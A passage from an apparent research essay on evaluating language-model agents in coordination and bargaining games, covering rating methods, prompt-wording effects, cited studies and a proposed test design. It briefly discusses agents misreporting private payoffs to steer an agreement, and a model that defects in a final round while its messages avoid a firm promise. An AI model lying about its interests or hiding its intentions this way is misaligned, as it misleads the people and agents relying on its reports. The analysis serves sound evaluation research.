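All three agents are equally good by average payoff. But a simple average amounts to assuming that every opponent is equally likely, as *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) explains. If a developer enters a second copy of the sum agent, the averages become 1.375 for the sum agents, 1.25 for the stubborn agent and 0.75 for the minimum agent. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents a method in which adding copies of an agent leaves the other ratings unchanged. When Tewolde and colleagues let models sign contracts, GPT-5.2 ranked third of six by average payoff but tied for first by deviation ratings.

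Elo ratings measure something else. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives the formula, in which *r* stands for a player's rating:

chance that player *i* beats player *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*)/400))

To use Elo ratings here, researchers would have to define winning, perhaps as earning more than one's partner. The stubborn agent then wins half its games with sum agents and draws all its other games. If each kind of agent plays the other two equally often and a draw counts as half a win, the stubborn agent gets the highest rating, about 60 points above the minimum agent and 120 above the sum agent. Yet two stubborn agents never meet, and the ratings can't distinguish this from meeting at Stravinsky because both count as draws. Elo is meant for games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It predicts which player will win, which is useful to know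 about a negotiator but is a poor measure of cooperation.

Evolutionary weighting shows which agents would remain if users kept switching to those that earned more. In the evenly split population without stubborn agents, sum agents earn more, so they spread until every agent follows the sum rule. If sum agents start with less than 4/9 of the population, the minimum agents take over instead. Agreement rises to 100% in both cases because one of the two principles has disappeared. The remaining users benefit, but this doesn't show that agents with different principles can agree.

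A model's ranking can also change with the mix of models in the population. Tewolde and colleagues found that, in the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B was second best when all six models were equally common and second worst after 1,000 steps of simulated switching. They point out that in games like these, researchers can measure an agent's performance only relative to some population.

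The size of the simulated population can change which model selection favors. Huynh and colleagues found that with six agents, which form a single group, selection favored Qwen3-235B, the model that tended to pay least. Within a group, a model that pays less keeps more. When the risk of disaster was 90%, groups whose mix of models reflected this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when all models were equally common. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

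### What the agents know about the game

Huynh and colleagues also varied the instructions. Their original prompt described a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach its target and didn't state the player's own goal. A second version used neutral wording, and a third added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows how much of its 40 units each model paid when the risk was zero and paying helped nobody:

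| Model | Original instructions | Neutral wording | Neutral, with own payoff as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal nearly eliminated pointless payments by two models and greatly reduced Qwen's. Much of the apparent cooperation seems to have been a default that the models followed when they had no stated goal. The researchers tried only one wording of the goal, and only with copies of the same model.

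In the concert game, the instructions could produce perfect agreement without any bargaining. If researchers tell both agents to maximize the sum of their payoffs, both should go to Bach, and if they tell both to help the worse-off player, both should go to Stravinsky.

The names of the actions can have the same effect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests a version of a cooperation game with the two actions named "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and criticizes researchers for rarely checking how much such wording matters. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, such labels could not be neutral, because calling either concert the fair one would mean choosing a welfare function.

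Letting agents communicate can help researchers tell why they fail to coordinate. If two agents choose different concerts when they can't exchange messages but the same one when they can, they probably had trouble predicting each other. If each announces its choice and they still go to different concerts, stubbornness or a disagreement about principle is more likely. Researchers should also check each agent's payoff, since messages might raise the rate of agreement only by letting one agent insist first.

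Stastny and colleagues' agents knew each other's payoffs, but agents with private payoffs can lie about them. Suppose the friends agree to choose the concert with the larger total, and B falsely claims that Stravinsky is worth 4 to it. The reported totals are then 5 for Bach and 6 for Stravinsky, so B gets its favorite. If they instead agree to help the worse-off player, A can claim that Stravinsky is worth only 0.5 to it, which makes Bach appear better for the worse-off player. The friends still meet in both cases, and only comparing their claims with the real payoffs would reveal the lie.

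### The same outcome by different routes

Two studies examine both the outcomes agents reach and how they reach them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares people, language models and purpose-built programs in a three-player trading game. Players hold colored chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, and they know only their own values. They take turns proposing trades, such as four red chips for three green ones. The researchers recruited 216 people to play, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and "Bayesian" programs. The Bayesian programs updated their estimates of other players' values after each accepted or rejected offer.

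In the version with three colors, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, so by this measure GPT-4o could replace human traders without lowering the total gain. But people mostly proposed to exchange similar numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss to themselves, and other copies of the models readily accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more chips than they offered and were often rejected, yet they achieved the highest totals, 74% to 80% across the three versions of the game.

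The study never mixed different kinds of player, so whatever GPT-4o gave away went to another copy of GPT-4o and still counted in the group's total. A firm using such an agent against a Bayesian program might do much worse, but the experiment didn't test this. The two language models date from 2024, so the method is more useful now than the results.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models and 50 people on 24 games, and scored their behavior, stated reasons and messages separately. In one repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, so its cooperation rate was 90%. The score for self-interest in its stated reasons rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly but avoided a firm promise about the final round.

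Xie and colleagues describe the model's last-round defection as opportunism that the cooperation rate would hide. But both models were prompted to maximize their own total payoff and told when the game would end. Defecting followed those instructions, so it is better evidence of how the model would behave under them than of its character.

Reasoning models tended to score much higher on their stated reasons than on their messages. In the hardest group of games, which involve hidden information, GPT-5 Pro scored 92 for reasons and 67 for messages. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned these scores and was also one of the models tested. However, checks with three human experts and a second judge model supported the main findings. A model's stated reasons may also differ from the process that produced its choice.

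Even the behavior score, which needs no judge, reflects a view of fairness. For Bach or Stravinsky, it gives equal weight to meeting, equal payoffs, giving way and efficiency. Taken literally, this formula would give two agents 50 out of 100 if each went to the other's favorite concert and both got nothing, because they would earn full credit for equal payoffs and giving way but none for meeting or efficiency. A player that chose at random scored 52, so a score in the fifties is not a good result.

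The scoring formula probably also affects how closely the two kinds of game seem related. Across the eleven models, behavior scores in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky correlate at 0.62, compared with −0.08 for the similar games in VS-BENCH. The correlation falls to 0.43 without Mistral Large 3, which scored lowest in both games. Some of it may reflect general ability, and some may arise because the score for Bach or Stravinsky rewards giving way, which an accommodating model would do in any game.

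### A test that separates the two problems

A better test would vary the temptation to defect and the conflict over division independently, and keep everything else the same. Stastny and colleagues' four games cover three of the four combinations, omitting the one with neither feature. They also include both grid games and payoff tables, which differ in many other ways. The following design uses one set of rules throughout. Its payoffs are those of the concert game multiplied by four, so that they are all whole numbers.

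1. In each round, two agents choose between contracts X and Y. If they choose differently, both get 0.
2. If they choose the same contract, each decides whether to keep it or break it. Breaking a contract costs the other player 3 points.
3. After each round, there is a 90% chance of another.

Two changes to the payoffs produce the four games:

| | Breaking costs the breaker 1 point | Breaking earns the breaker 1 point |
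|---|---|---|
| **X and Y both pay (12, 6)** | Coordination only | Temptation to defect |
| **X pays (16, 4) and Y pays (8, 8)** | Conflict over division | Both problems |

In the right-hand column, each player gains 1 by breaking a contract, but both lose 2 if both do. The threat of lasting retaliation is enough to stop patient players from breaking contracts. The design also avoids the ambiguity of the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma, in which B might defect for fairness. If B breaks contract X, the payoffs change from (16,4) to (13,5). The players could average (14,5) by choosing Y one time in four, so breaking contracts is a wasteful way to make the payoffs more equal.

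Each model should play both roles with copies of itself and with a fixed panel of independently built partners, so that adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. Some partners should follow the sum rule, some should follow the minimum rule, and some should pursue only their own interests. The panel should include both partners that adapt and partners that never change. Researchers should give the tested model each of these three goals in turn. They should run the games with and without messages, and with both open and private payoffs.

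For every combination, they should report how often the agents chose the same contract, how often they kept it, and what each player earned. The drop in matching choices from the top row to the bottom measures the effect of conflict over division, and the drop in kept contracts from the left column to the right measures the effect of temptation. With 100 games per pairing, the margin of error on the share of games that end in a stable agreement is at most about 10 percentage points.

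Researchers could then check whether the models that keep contracts in the top right game also reach agreement in the bottom left game. They would need many models, because with 15, two unrelated abilities could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 by chance. Even with 40, the range would be about −0.3 to 0.3.
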